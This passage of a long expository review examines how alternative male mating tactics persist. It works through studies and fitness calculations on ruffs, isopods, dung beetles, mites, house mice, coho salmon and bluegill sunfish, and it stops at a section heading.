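Breeding independents have a lot of testosterone in their blood and little androstenedione, a weaker hormone that the body can convert to and from testosterone. Satellites and faeders have the reverse. Loveland and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring gene activity in 17 independents, 10 satellites and 9 faeders during the breeding season. They took 229 samples from the brain, pituitary gland, adrenal glands, liver and testes.

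The best candidate was *HSD17B2*, a gene inside the inversion whose enzyme turns testosterone into androstenedione. It was more active in satellites and faeders than in independents in several tissues, including the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that regulates hormone production. In the brain areas sampled, the inverted copy accounted for 80 to 100 per cent of the gene's activity in satellites and 91 to 100 per cent in faeders.

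The enzyme itself also differs. In laboratory assays, the satellite version had nearly five times the top speed of the independent version, and the faeder version had two and a half times. But the satellite version needs much more testosterone to approach its top speed. Dividing each version's top speed by the testosterone concentration at which it reaches half that speed gives a better measure of efficiency when testosterone is scarce. On this measure, the faeder enzyme was 3.3 times as efficient as the independent one, and the satellite enzyme only 1.4 times. Changing a single amino acid in the independent enzyme doubled its efficiency.

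The testes of satellites and faeders contained seven to eight times as much testosterone as those of independents, although the researchers had expected to find little. The gene *HSD17B2* had low activity in the testes and did not differ between the types, so the researchers sampled the blood of nine males. In blood, the gene was almost inactive in independents but extremely active in satellites and faeders.

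They conclude that satellites and faeders make plenty of testosterone in the testes, where sperm production needs it, and break it down quickly once it enters the blood. The hypothalamus, exposed to little testosterone, may then stimulate the testes to make more. Freie Universität Berlin's *Super Enzyme Helps Regulate Testosterone in Male Birds* (2025) simplifies the finding by saying that independents lack the enzyme entirely. In the paper, independents had lower enzyme activity in several tissues, but only their blood had almost none.

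The enzyme convincingly explains the hormone difference, although the blood result comes from nine birds and nobody has switched the gene off in a living ruff. It is much less certain that the enzyme explains the behaviour, because the inversion contains about 100 genes and *HSD17B2* also acts on other sex hormones, including oestradiol, which many male birds need for territorial behaviour. The hormone difference also seems to develop late. According to the preprint *A supergene affects steroid metabolism during early ontogeny in a bird*, chicks of all three types have similar average levels of testosterone and androstenedione.

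### Equal fitness across two sexes

The equal-fitness argument for the isopod compared different kinds of male. In ruffs, the inverted copies spend about half their time in females, so their fitness depends on the reproductive success of both the males and the females that carry them.

Let relative fitness be a bird's average number of surviving young divided by the average for its sex. Every chick has one mother and one father, so the two sexes count equally. While a dominant allele is rare, almost all its carriers mate with non-carriers and pass it to half their young. It keeps its share of the population when

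(relative fitness of carrier males + relative fitness of carrier females) / 2 ≈ 1.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a population of constant size includes 50 male and 50 female carriers, and that the average bird leaves two surviving young. If the female carriers have a relative fitness of 0.8, they leave 80 young, of which 40 are carriers. To keep the number of carriers at 100, the male carriers must produce the other 60. They must therefore leave 120 young, which requires a relative fitness of 1.2. A biologist who studied only the males would find that carriers did 20 per cent better than average, and might wrongly conclude that the type was spreading.

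This approximation leaves out the embryos that die with two inverted copies. Suppose that inverted copies make up a fraction p of all copies in the population. With random mating, an inverted copy ends up beside another one with probability p and is lost. If carriers otherwise have a fitness of 1 + s, averaged over both sexes, and non-carriers have a fitness of 1, the inversion keeps its share when

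s = p / (1 − 2p).

| Inverted copies as a share of all copies | Birds carrying one | Inverted copies lost in dead embryos | Extra fitness carriers need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | about 10% | 5% | 6% |
| 10% | about 18% | 10% | 12.5% |

The harm grows as the inversion becomes more common, so it can stop the inversion from spreading even if a satellite's success with females never changes. For example, a constant advantage of 12.5 per cent would hold carriers at about 18 per cent of the population. The stable shares of the three types in the wild are therefore weaker evidence of frequency-dependent mating success than they first appear.

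Faeders are harder to explain this way. A faeder copy is also lethal when paired with a satellite copy, and satellites are far more common than faeders. A faeder's losses therefore depend mainly on the number of satellites and would barely change if faeders became twice as common. If fitness were constant and the same in both sexes, whichever inverted version had the fitter carriers would eventually replace the other. Both have survived, which suggests that another factor is involved, perhaps that faeder males do better when they are rare.

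### How badly carrier females do

Giraldo-Deck, Loveland and colleagues (2022), in *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene*, followed 118 independent, 48 satellite and 20 faeder females (named for the male type whose genes they carry) in a captive flock from 2017 to 2019. The researchers incubated all the eggs under the same conditions and reared the chicks by hand, so differences in survival reflected the eggs and chicks rather than the mothers' care.

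Faeder females laid fewer and smaller eggs, and more of their embryos died. In the time a group of independent females would lay 100 eggs and produce 24.7 fledglings, the same number of satellite females would produce 16.3, and the same number of faeder females would produce 3.0. The difference between independents and satellites was not statistically clear. The faeder shortfall was clear, but its size is uncertain, since the plausible range for faeders is 0.5 to 15.8 fledglings. Only six of the 20 faeder females laid eggs that developed.

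Giraldo-Deck and colleagues then calculated how successful each type of male would have to be, relative to the average male, to keep the three types at their present shares. Assuming random mating and equal survival, and allowing for the lethal embryos, they got 0.94 for independents, 1.20 for satellites and 2.94 for faeders. They inferred these figures by assuming that the population is stable, rather than by measuring male success.

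The faeder figure is also uncertain. If faeder females have about 12 per cent of the fitness of other females, the simple formula requires faeder males to have a fitness of about 1.9, not 2.94. The model's figure is higher mainly because it uses a separate faeder share for each sex, taken from a wild sample in which faeders were rarer among males. That sample apparently contained only one adult faeder of each sex, and one more faeder male would have lowered the required fitness to roughly 2. The published range of 1.91 to 3.10 allows for uncertainty in the females' breeding, but not for the small number of faeders in the sample.

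Even so, a requirement of about 2 is large. Longer life could make up part of the shortfall, but to make up all of it, faeder females would need to live about eight times as long as independent females, or faeder males about three times as long as independent males. The researchers reasonably consider this unrealistic. In their model, independent mothers raise 88 per cent of all faeder fledglings, so the faeder allele survives mostly because faeder males mate with independent females.

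The disadvantage measured in captivity may be larger or smaller in the wild, where mothers have to incubate their eggs and protect their chicks from predators. But finding a disadvantage in those three seasons is unlikely to be due to chance, because none of the young faeder females in Lank and colleagues' earlier breeding work had produced a chick in the seasons observed.

### Has the inversion decayed?

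The females may breed poorly because harmful mutations have built up in the inverted copy. A bird with an inverted copy always has a normal one too, which can mask a broken gene, and without recombination, selection is less able to remove the mutations. Giraldo-Deck and colleagues suggested that such mutations had damaged genes that females need to reproduce.

Hill and colleagues found much less decay than this explanation implies. None of the roughly 100 genes on the satellite version had a mutation that cut its protein short with a premature stop signal, though four had shifts in their reading frame. The satellite version had gained less than 20,000 letters of repetitive DNA and was slightly shorter than the normal one. In 68 of 82 genes, the protein had fewer changes than expected if selection had stopped removing harmful ones. The result for the faeder version was very similar, which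 matters most here because faeder females are the ones that breed badly.

So widespread decay is probably not the explanation, but damage to one or two important genes could be. The females may also be harmed by the same changes that help the males. Faeder females are small, and *How inversion variants can shape neural circuitry* reports that carriers of both sexes have lower testosterone than independents. If the same changes harm females and help males, selection cannot easily remove the harm without also losing the benefit.

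The low level of damage also raises doubts about the inversion's age. Even the broken fragment of *CENPN* is nearly as well preserved as the intact gene, which would be odd after almost four million years. Hill and colleagues suggest that the present inversion formed more recently, or that ruffs acquired it by interbreeding with another species. They compared DNA from 15 related species and found no donor, so they propose that the donor may be extinct. The 3.8-million-year figure is therefore best understood as the age of the split between the sequences, and the inversion itself could be much younger.

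### The missing half of the account

Nobody has made the equivalent measurements for males in the wild. Lank and colleagues noted in 2013 that earlier comparisons of the types' fitness had considered only the mating success of ornamented males, which leaves out every faeder. Widemo's 1998 study is one of those comparisons, so it can't show that faeders do better when they are rare, though Hill and colleagues cite it when they describe all three types as apparently under strong negative frequency-dependent selection. Lank and colleagues also doubted that the three types keep one another in balance as in rock–paper–scissors, because faeders are so scarce that a change in their numbers would hardly affect the other two.

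Counting matings on a lek would not fill this gap. *Large-scale sampling of potential breeding sites in male ruffs* (Kempenaers, Valcu and colleagues, 2025) reports that males may visit several possible breeding sites in one season, so an observer at a single lek could miss much of a male's success. Faeders' disproportionately large testes also suggest that they may fertilise more eggs per mating than other males. As with the isopod, a proper test would need data on paternity in many wild broods and on survival from birth, but in ruffs it would have to cover both sexes. Biologists would also have to compare leks or years with different shares of each type to test frequency dependence.

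## How a conditional tactic persists although it pays less on average

The inherited types of isopod and ruff must leave about as many young as each other in the long run. Under a conditional strategy, weak males can sneak and leave fewer young than the fighters in every generation without sneaking becoming rarer.

### One rule and two fitness curves

Gross explained this with a model in which each tactic has a fitness curve that shows how many offspring a male of a given status can expect from using it. Strong males gain much more from fighting than weak males do, so the fighting curve is steep, while the sneaking curve is often flatter. The curves cross at the switchpoint. Males above it do better by fighting and males below it do better by sneaking, so the best rule is to change tactics there. If the curves never crossed, one tactic would be better for every male and the other would not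 last.

Suppose that males' status, s, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A male who fights has 4s offspring, and a male who sneaks has one, whatever his status. The two tactics yield the same number of offspring when 4s = 1, at a status of 0.25. If all males sneak below that status and fight above it, a quarter of them sneak and have one offspring each. The fighters have an average status of 0.625, so they average 2.5 offspring.

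Fighters average more offspring than sneakers because they are stronger males. Sneakers have an average status of 0.125, so they would average only half an offspring if they fought. By sneaking they average one, which is still far fewer than the fighters average.

Selection doesn't remove sneaking, because no allele codes for it. Sneakers and fighters pass on the same rule, and selection can only favour one rule over another. A mutation that changes the rule will be carried by both strong and weak males, so its success depends on its carriers' average reproductive success across the whole range of status.

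| Rule | Average offspring of the males that carry it |
|---|---|
| Always fight | 2.00 |
| Sneak below 0.10, otherwise fight | 2.08 |
| Sneak below 0.25, otherwise fight | 2.125 |
| Sneak below 0.40, otherwise fight | 2.08 |
| Always sneak | 1.00 |

An allele for always fighting makes no difference to its strong carriers, which would have fought anyway, but it halves the average number of offspring its weak carriers have. The allele therefore declines, even though all its carriers use the tactic that yields more offspring on average.

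The argument needs another step if status runs in families. Fighters would then leave more sons, most of those sons would be strong enough to fight, and sneaking might die out after all. Wiegmann, Angeloni and colleagues (2004), in *Negative maternal or paternal effects on tactic inheritance under a conditional strategy*, explain why this need not happen, building on models by Repka and Gross. Let p be the share of males that fight, and let r be a fighter's average number of sons divided by a sneaker's. A fraction f of fighters' sons become fighters, and a fraction k of sneakers' sons do. The share of fighters in the next generation is

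p′ = [p × r × f + (1 − p) × k] / [p × r + (1 − p)].

In the example, p is 0.75 and r is 2.5. If 80 per cent of fighters' sons and 37.5 per cent of sneakers' sons become fighters, p′ is also 0.75, so the mixture stays the same. Fighters have so many sons that the weak 20 per cent who become sneakers make up about 70 per cent of the next generation's sneakers. Wiegmann and colleagues show that the mixture also recovers from a disturbance, as long as both kinds of father have some sons of each kind. If every fighter's son fought, sneaking would disappear.

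Their own data come from smallmouth bass, in which neither tactic is parasitic. Large males spawn at age three, while small ones wait and grow. The early spawners averaged about 4,500 eggs in their nests and the others about 1,100, yet only 11 per cent of males spawned early. An early spawner is large for his age but smaller than the older males, so he spawns later in the season than they do. His sons therefore have less time to grow in their first year, stay small, and usually have to wait. The researchers estimate that at least 89 per cent of early spawners' sons wait. Waiting remains common, although it is less successful on average, because early spawners keep producing sons that wait.

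### What moves the switchpoint

Anything that changes the payoff of one tactic more than the other moves the switchpoint, where the curves cross. If a predator mainly catches the conspicuous fighters, and the value of fighting falls from 4s to 3s, the switchpoint rises from 0.25 to 0.33. A male with a status of 0.3 used to do better by fighting and now does better by sneaking. If sneaking becomes harder instead, and brings only 0.6 offspring, the switchpoint falls to 0.15.

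Crowding can have either effect, depending on which tactic it hurts more. It often hurts territorial males because they have more intruders to drive off. In zebrafish, territorial males sired more young than other males at low density, but *Genetic analysis of male reproductive success in relation to density* found no significant difference at high density. Females can respond to crowding too. Gross cites work on goldeneye ducks in which, as density changed, females changed how much they invested in their own nests and in laying eggs in other females' nests.

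Stronger rivals have a different effect, because a male's status depends on the males around him. Gross gives the example of a 10 cm male that sneaks in a group where his rival measures 15 cm, but fights in another group where his rival measures 5 cm. A switchpoint measured in centimetres therefore differs between groups, even if they share the same rule about status. Selection for larger bodies also cannot eliminate low status, since some males will always be smaller than the rest.

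Frequency dependence can act at the same time without making the two tactics' average numbers of offspring equal. Suppose that sneaking brings 1.5 − 2x offspring, where x is the share of males that sneak. When a quarter of them do, sneaking still brings one offspring, so the switchpoint is 0.25 as before. When the predator arrives and reduces the value of fighting to 3s, more males sneak, but each additional sneaker makes sneaking less rewarding, so the switchpoint rises only to 0.30 instead of 0.33. Sneakers then average 0.9 offspring and fighters 1.95.

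Repka and Gross modelled status and frequency together in 1995. According to Wiegmann and colleagues, the population in this model has a single equilibrium mixture of tactics, even if the tactics are heritable and unequal in fitness.

### Changing the diet of beetles

Gross proposed testing the model by changing either males' status or the fitness curves while holding the other constant. Diet experiments on horned dung beetles change status. In *Environmental control of horn length dimorphism in the beetle Onthophagus acuminatus*, Emlen (1994) varied the amount of food available to the larvae of a Panamanian species. Food affects adult body size, and the sons' horn lengths depended on their body size. Their fathers' horns had no detectable effect in either the experimental or the control population. *Proximate determination of male horn dimorphism in the beetle Onthophagus taurus* reports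 a similar result for another species, in which a father's form predicted neither the horns nor the body size of his sons.

The switchpoint in these beetles depends on diet as well as body size. *Diet alters male horn allometry in the beetle Onthophagus acuminatus* (Emlen, 1997) describes later breeding experiments in which diet changed the relation between horn length and body size. One possible explanation is that a larva's diet indicates how large its rivals will be. When food is good, other males will also be large, so a male of a given size has lower status. The experiments don't establish this explanation.

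The diet experiments are strong evidence that conditions decide which males grow horns. They are weaker evidence that this rule benefits the males, because nobody measured how a small male would have done with horns. Gross noted in 1996 that nobody had calculated the fitness of the two forms at the switchpoint. Selection experiments later revealed modest inherited differences in the threshold, which comparisons of fathers with sons can miss.

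### Crowding mites

Experiments on mites come closer to measuring the fitness curves. In the soil mite *Caloglyphus berlesei* (*Sancassania berlesei* in later papers), fighters have a thickened third pair of legs that they use to kill other males. Scramblers lack these weapons and don't attack. Heavier juveniles tend to become fighters, but crowding suppresses the fighter form.

Gross cites Radwan's 1993 experiments as evidence that density affects both the success of the two forms and which one a male develops into. Radwan estimated each form's success from its matings. In colonies with two males of each form, fighters did better, mainly because in over half of these colonies one fighter killed all the other males. In colonies with 30 males of each form, scramblers did better, mainly because fighters killed one another more often. A male that becomes a fighter only in a small colony therefore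 develops into the form that is more successful in a colony of that size.

Tomkins, LeBas and colleagues, in *Testing the status-dependent ESS* (evolutionarily stable strategy), studied three populations of the same species. They could turn most males in each population into fighters by lowering the density. So most of the males that became scramblers in crowded conditions could have become fighters, which is hard to explain if each form has its own allele. They also found some genetic association between a father's status and his sons' form, as expected if status is partly heritable.

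Observing males that use the wrong tactic would help measure the rule's benefit, but strong sneakers and weak fighters are rare in nature. *Fitness consequences of threshold trait expression subject to environmental cues* describes a way to produce such males in mites. Large colonies give off pheromones that suppress fighters, so the researchers altered the pheromone concentration to obtain high-status scramblers and low-status fighters. They estimated the fitness of both forms in populations of different sizes. Fighters were most successful in small populations and did worse as density rose, while scramblers did better. This is much more direct evidence that the mites' response to crowding is adaptive than a survey of naturally occurring males could provide.

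The important condition may be the number of rivals rather than their density. In a related mite, *Rhizoglyphus echinopus*, *Colony size, but not density, affects survival and mating success* reports that fighters and scramblers survived and mated about equally well in groups of eight, but that scramblers did better in larger colonies. This fits Radwan's explanation, since a fighter can kill three rivals but not 50. The study did not settle whether heavier juveniles gain more than lighter ones by becoming fighters, the part of the rule about status. It also used equal numbers of the two forms throughout, so frequency dependence may have contributed.

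Mite species differ in the cues they use. *Male morph determination in 2 species of acarid mites* found that a poor diet reduced the proportion of fighters in *C. berlesei* and *Rhizoglyphus robini*, but crowding reduced it only in *C. berlesei*.

### House mice that ignore empty nests

Unlike a beetle or mite, whose form is fixed before adulthood, a male house mouse can change tactics from one month to the next. *Male reproductive tactics in house mice* (Darmis, Vezyrakis and Guenther, 2025) followed 244 males descended from wild German mice in four enclosures of about 20 square metres, each with 12 nest-boxes and unlimited food. Every four or five weeks, the researchers caught all the mice. They classed a male as territorial if he was the only adult male in a nest-box, and as a roamer if he was outside the nest-boxes.

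A single observation each month is a crude measure, so the researchers set up two more populations with antennas at the nest-box entrances to check the classifications. The males they had classed as territorial did spend much more time inside the boxes.

Status had the expected effect. Heavier males were more likely to be territorial, and each extra gram made a roamer about 20 per cent more likely to take over a nest-box. Roaming was also more common in larger populations and when there were more males per sexually active female.

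But status left much unexplained. Territorial males averaged 30.5 grams, only slightly more than roamers at 28.9. Among males of the same weight, the odds of roaming rose by about 22 per cent with each month of age. Some nest-boxes were empty every time the researchers checked, so a shortage of nest-boxes cannot fully explain why males roamed.

Empty nest-boxes are compatible with the switchpoint model, because a weak male may do better by roaming than by defending a territory. Territorial males had a higher risk of death, and Darmis and colleagues suggest that the effort of holding a nest-box may deter some males. They also suggest that some roamers may be too unattractive to benefit from one. They did not give roamers territories to test either idea.

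Some males also had lasting tendencies. Of the 199 males classified more than once, 61 always roamed, nine were always territorial and 129 switched at least once. About 18 per cent of the variation in tactic came from consistent differences between individuals, which the researchers call a personality component. Their calculation allowed for age but not weight, so some of the 18 per cent may be due to males staying heavy or light throughout the study.

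Darmis and colleagues conclude that the tactics have equal average fitness. Including males that never reproduced, males that were always territorial averaged 2.47 surviving offspring, males that always roamed averaged 1.91, and males that switched averaged 2.45. These differences were not statistically significant, but only 19 males were always territorial, too few to rule out a real difference of this size.

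Other figures in the study suggest that there was a difference. Among the 104 males with complete records, 22 of the 61 that always roamed reproduced (36 per cent), compared with 28 of the other 43 (65 per cent). Among males that did reproduce, roaming had no detectable effect on the number of young. If roaming males were less likely to reproduce and had no more young when they did, they had fewer young on average. The evidence is therefore better described as failing to show a difference than as confirming that the averages were equal.

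### Strong males that sneak

Some real sneakers are among the most successful males in the population, although calling sneaking the "best of a bad job" implies that sneakers are inferior males. In the example with 4s, sneakers are inferior because the example assumes it.

Candolin and Vlieger (2013), in *Should Attractive Males Sneak*, put threespine sticklebacks in pools in groups of eight males and used DNA to identify the eggs' fathers. Males with their own nests did most of the sneaking, and those that fertilised the most eggs by courtship also tended to fertilise the most by sneaking. For these males, sneaking added to the offspring they got from courtship rather than replacing it. Dense artificial plants made sneaking harder and less common. In a separate experiment, males with eggs in their nests spent less time inspecting a courting neighbour than males with empty nests did. A male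 that goes off to sneak leaves his nest unguarded, so he has more to lose when there are eggs in it.

Coho salmon are a different kind of exception, because a male keeps one tactic for life. Young coho grow in fresh water before going to sea. Most males return as large "hooknoses" and fight for females, but those that grew faster as juveniles return early as small "jacks" and sneak. Young, Cluney and Weir (2020), in *Fisheries‐induced evolution of alternative male life history tactics in Coho salmon*, describe a threshold: juveniles that reach a certain size or condition by a certain age become jacks, and the rest become hooknoses. Hatcheries that breed only from hooknoses still produce jacks, because hatchery fish grow unusually fast.

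Gross argued that if the fastest-growing juveniles choose to become jacks, it must be because jacks have higher average fitness than hooknoses. This follows from his model as long as faster growth doesn't reduce a male's success in either tactic. Both tactics give equal fitness at the switchpoint, and all the jacks grow faster than that, while all the hooknoses grow more slowly. But the argument only predicts the jacks' fitness, because it assumes that the fish follow the best rule.

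In *Reproductive success of jack and full-size males in a wild coho salmon population*, King, Tallmon and colleagues (2023) used DNA from nearly every coho that returned to an Alaskan creek from 2009 to 2019, about 8,000 fish, to count how many of each male's offspring came back as adults. Jacks averaged 0.7 returning offspring and full-size males 1.1. When a female had young by both kinds of male, a jack fathered the majority in only about 15 per cent of cases. Even so, jacks fathered 23 per cent of all the offspring that returned.

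These results count only males that survived to return, so they don't necessarily contradict Gross. In this population, jacks spend six months at sea and full-size males spend a year, so more of the future full-size males probably die before returning. With averages of 0.7 for jacks and 1.1 for full-size males, the two tactics would break even if about 64 per cent of the males alive after six months survived the rest of the year. If fewer survived, jacks would do better per male that went to sea. The study doesn't give this survival rate, so Gross's prediction remains open.

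Jacks' success may also be frequency-dependent. In 2010, when jacks made up 74 per cent of the males, the average jack had only 23 per cent of the success of the average full-size male. In 2012, when they made up about a quarter, the figure was 96 per cent. But in 2015 jacks made up only 21 per cent of males and the figure was 32 per cent, so scarcity alone doesn't explain the differences between years.

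Fishing offers a large-scale test of what happens when guarding males face more danger. Until it closed after the 1993 season, a fishery off Oregon took mainly three-year-old coho, which included hooknoses but not the two-year-old jacks. In 43 of 46 populations, Young and colleagues found a higher proportion of jacks during the fishery than afterwards. Some of this difference was inevitable, because boats removed hooknoses before anyone counted them on the spawning grounds. But the researchers argue that fishing also favoured males with an inherited tendency to become jacks. They therefore reject Gross's assumption that all males share the same threshold.

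A jack had high status as a juvenile but is among the smallest males on the spawning ground, so whether he is "making the best of a bad job" depends on which stage we consider. The phrase suits a male whose poor condition leaves him no better choice, as may be true of the horseshoe crab satellites, but not a fast-growing salmon that could have become a hooknose or a stickleback that already has a nest full of eggs.

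### Are sneakers really less successful?

Shuster and Wade raised the more basic objection that many sneakers may seem less successful only because researchers have left out the guarding males that did not mate. Shuster (2011), in *Differences in relative fitness among alternative mating tactics might be more apparent than real*, argues that both Gross's model and the idea of a "bad job" encourage this mistake by focusing on males that mate.

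His example is the African striped mouse, which Schradin and Lindholm (2011) studied for three years. Some males hold territories with groups of females, some roam, and others stay in the group where they were born. In the year when population density was highest, territorial males sired about ten times as many young as roamers and about 100 times as many as those that stayed home. At intermediate density, territorial males and roamers did about equally well. At low density, all the males roamed.

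Shuster objects that the paper reports average numbers of offspring without the full distribution, so readers cannot tell whether the averages include unmated males. He also argues that three generations are too few to show that the tactics differ in long-run fitness. Yearly fluctuations in success could reflect negative frequency dependence, which might equalise the tactics' fitnesses over a longer period.

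The point about distributions is fair, but including the unmated males would not necessarily help his case. The unmated males he mentions in the striped mouse study were roamers and males that had stayed at home. If the averages left them out, including them would lower the success of those two tactics and widen the gap. Leaving out unmated males exaggerates the advantage of guarding only if enough of them were guarding males. The yearly changes may also have a simpler explanation, because density differed between the years and can change the payoffs by itself.

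Gross's model doesn't depend on the mistake either. The example with 4s counts every male, and the averages still differ by a factor of two and a half. King and colleagues also included returning males with no surviving offspring, and jacks still had the lower average, though counting males that died at sea might reverse that result. Shuster and Wade's requirement of equal fitness is relevant only if males inherit different alleles, for example for the threshold.

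Comparing the average sneaker with the average fighter therefore cannot show whether a tactic is conditional. It is more useful to compare a male's success with what he would have achieved using the other tactic. To address the criticism that support for the model was more apparent than real, Tomkins and colleagues changed the density around developing mites. The pheromone experiment went further by measuring the success of males that had developed into the form their status would not normally have produced.

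## Bluegill sunfish: a lifelong tactic whose cause is disputed

Biologists have used the bluegill sunfish as evidence for both explanations. An early study concluded that its two male life histories had equal fitness, as expected of inherited types. A later study found that their fitness was far from equal and concluded that the difference between the life histories was probably not genetic. A male keeps the same life history until he dies, but it is still unclear whether he inherits it or adopts it because of how he grows when young.

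### Two male lives in Lake Opinicon

Most of the evidence comes from Lake Opinicon in Ontario. Gross and Charnov (1980), in *Alternative male life histories in Bluegill Sunfish*, described two kinds of male there. Parentals build nests and mature at about age seven, while the parasitic males, called cuckolders, mature at about two. Cuckolders start as sneakers and become satellites at four or five, when they are as big as an adult female.

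The nests lie almost rim to rim in colonies of 8 to 150 males. When a school of females arrives, they enter the nests one at a time to release eggs, and other males rush or drift in to release sperm. Gross and Charnov watched from towers and by diving between 1976 and 1979. They defined parentals, sneakers and satellites from the behaviour of 72 fish, then tested the three categories on another 41, all of which fit. They also classified 148 more males by behaviour before catching them to measure their size and age.

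The three groups differed clearly in age, length and weight, with satellites in the middle, so satellites could have been young parentals. However, six-year-old males were absent from the colonies, so a satellite would have had to stop breeding for a while before becoming a parental.

A population studied by Dominey gives stronger evidence that satellites and nest-owning males follow separate life paths. Taborsky and Brockmann report that both groups there averaged six years old. If satellites became nest owners as they aged, they should have been younger on average than the nest owners.

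As a cuckolder grows, it switches from sneaking to mimicking females. Cornwell and Neff (2026), in *Differential investment in growth and reproduction optimizes a life-history trade-off*, found that small and large cuckolders reproduced more successfully than medium-sized ones, which are probably too big to sneak well and too small to pass as females. *Male size and mating tactic influence proximity to females during sperm competition* also reports that a short body was important for sneakers but not for satellites, the female mimics. Cuckolders grow slowly around the time they mature, but from age three they grow about as fast as parentals of the same age, even though those parentals are still immature. Cornwell and Neff suggest that this later growth gets cuckolders through the less successful medium sizes.

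### The share of males and the share of eggs

The fitness of the two tactics seems hard to compare, because parentals start breeding five years later than cuckolders and many die before then. Gross and Charnov found a method that needs only two numbers.

Let c be the share of males that become cuckolders, counted when the two lives diverge, and let k be the share of all eggs that cuckolders fertilise. If there are N males and E eggs, the average male on each path fertilises

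cuckolder path: kE / cN

parental path: (1 − k)E / (1 − c)N.

Dividing the first by the second gives the relative fitness of cuckolders:

k(1 − c) / [c(1 − k)].

This equals 1 when k = c. So if the two tactics have equal fitness, the share of males that become cuckolders must equal the share of eggs that cuckolders fertilise. Survival doesn't appear in the formula because N already includes the males that die before breeding.

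Suppose 200 of 1,000 males become cuckolders and the other 800 delay breeding. Only 80 of the 800 survive to build nests, and cuckolders fertilise 20 per cent of 100,000 eggs.

| | Cuckolder path | Parental path |
|---|---|---|
| Males that start on it | 200 | 800 |
| Males that breed | 200 | 80 |
| Eggs fertilised | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Eggs per breeding male | 100 | 1,000 |
| Eggs per male that started | 100 | 100 |

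Each breeding parental fertilises ten times as many eggs as each cuckolder, but the two life histories are equally successful. This equality would not show in a count of only the breeding adults, because cuckolders would make up 71 per cent of the males but fertilise only 20 per cent of the eggs.

The rule treats all eggs as equally valuable, which is reasonable if the population is stable. In a growing population, early offspring count for more because they start breeding sooner. If the population grows by 5 per cent a year, an offspring born five years earlier is worth about 28 per cent more, so cuckolders could match parentals with a smaller share of the eggs. The rule also assumes that the young of both kinds of male survive equally well.

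Gross and Charnov used the rule in a model of natural selection to predict the equilibrium shares of the two types. They called their field test preliminary and its agreement with the model qualitative. Cogliati, Balshine and Neff (2014) write in *Competition and cuckoldry* that this first application found equal fitness. The share of cuckolders in the example is realistic, since about 20 per cent of the lake's males mature at age two, according to Milius's *Science News* article *Fishy Paternity Defense*.

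### How well cuckolders do at the nest

Gross and Charnov collected data on spawning behaviour. Such data can show that a cuckolder released sperm, but not how many eggs he fertilised. In *Genetic evidence for cuckoldry in bluegill*, Philipp and Gross bred fish of known genotype in ponds and used protein markers to trace the fathers, which confirmed that cuckolders fertilise eggs.

Fu, Neff and Gross (2001), in *Tactic-specific success in sperm competition*, combined field observations from the lake with genetic data and found that when a cuckolder and a parental released sperm over the same eggs, the cuckolder fertilised more of them. Sneakers also did better than satellites. A male may therefore become less successful at each spawning when he switches from sneaking to mimicking females. He could still gain overall if passing as a female got him into more spawnings, which would also explain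 why large cuckolders do well.

Cuckolders can win these contests and still father a minority of the young, because many spawnings involve no cuckolder. If cuckolders joined a quarter of spawnings and fertilised 80 per cent of the eggs each time, they would fertilise 20 per cent overall. The Gross–Charnov rule uses this overall share, so researchers have to sample nests that cuckolders missed as well as those they entered.

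Neff and Clare, in *Temporal variation in cuckoldry and paternity in two sunfish species*, sampled 60 bluegill nests from the 1993 season and used DNA to estimate the proportion of young fathered by each nest owner. Cuckoldry peaked in the middle third of the season, which is when it was lowest in pumpkinseed sunfish, a related species. Sampling only mid-season bluegill nests would therefore overestimate cuckolders' share of the young.

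Among the 16 bluegill parentals that Neff and Clare also weighed and measured, those in better condition (heavier for their length) had fathered a larger share of their broods. Neither length nor weight alone made a detectable difference. A well-fed male may defend his nest better, but 16 fish are too few to say much about the cause. Researchers were still studying the factors behind cuckolders' success in 2026, when Ducharme gave a talk at Western University titled *Ecological drivers of reproductive success in alternative reproductive tactics of Bluegill Sunfish*.

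### A later estimate puts cuckolders ahead

Neff and Lister (2007), in *Genetic life history effects on juvenile survival in bluegill*, tested whether the young of cuckolders and parentals survive equally well. They split each female's eggs into two batches, fertilising one with a cuckolder's sperm and the other with a parental's. This produced 25 pairs of families, each pair sharing a mother but not a father. They released the 18,455 larvae into an artificial habitat with safe and risky places to feed.

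About two months later, only 262 were alive, and genetic markers identified the parents of 254. More of the cuckolder's young had survived in 15 pairs and more of the parental's in seven. In the other three pairs, all the young had died. Neff and Lister combined the difference in survival with paternity data from wild nests and the proportion of males that followed each life history. They calculated that cuckolders had 1.87 times the fitness of parentals and concluded that the life histories were probably not a genetic polymorphism.

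Suppose again that 20 per cent of males are cuckolders. With 1.87 times the fitness of parentals, they would father about 32 per cent of the surviving young. If sons always took their father's type, cuckolders would increase from 20 to 32 per cent of males in one generation. Inheritance through mothers would slow the change, but two inherited types at equilibrium could not differ this much in fitness for long.

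The figure of 1.87 is much less certain than it sounds because it depends on so few families. If a father's type had no effect on survival, a split at least as uneven as 15 to seven would still occur by chance about 13 per cent of the time. This simple calculation ignores the size of the difference within each pair, so it isn't a full test of the result. The experiment also covered only two months, and bluegill live for years.

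The paternity data are another source of uncertainty. Neff and Clare, for example, assumed that cuckolders had fathered all the young that didn't belong to the nest owner. Cogliati and colleagues found that a similar assumption would have been badly wrong for the plainfin midshipman, in which guarding males court females with sound and small sneakers steal fertilisations. In three seasons they counted 508 guarding-type males and 47 sneakers, about 8 per cent of the males. Nest owners had fathered only 70 per cent of the 1,713 young tested.

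If sneakers had fathered all the rest, then by the rule they would be nearly five times as fit as guarding-type males. But on one beach where the researchers had sampled many of the adults, other guarding-type males had fathered 55 of the 132 stolen young, sneakers had fathered only ten, and the fathers of the other 67 were unknown. If we divide those 67 in the same proportions, guarding-type males are nearly twice as fit as sneakers. If sneakers fathered all 67, guarding-type males were only about 0.4 times as fit, and if sneakers fathered none of them, about 3.9 times. Cogliati and colleagues conclude that guarding-type males probably do better, but the rule depends on knowing which males stole the fertilisations. If bluegill parentals also steal fertilisations from their neighbours, the cuckolders' advantage is smaller than 1.87.

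Cogliati and colleagues take equal fitness between tactics as evidence of a genetic polymorphism and unequal fitness as evidence of a conditional strategy. Since a conditional strategy also allows equal fitness, only a large and lasting inequality could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would need paternity and survival estimates from several generations to show that the inequality lasts in bluegill.

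### Genes or early growth?

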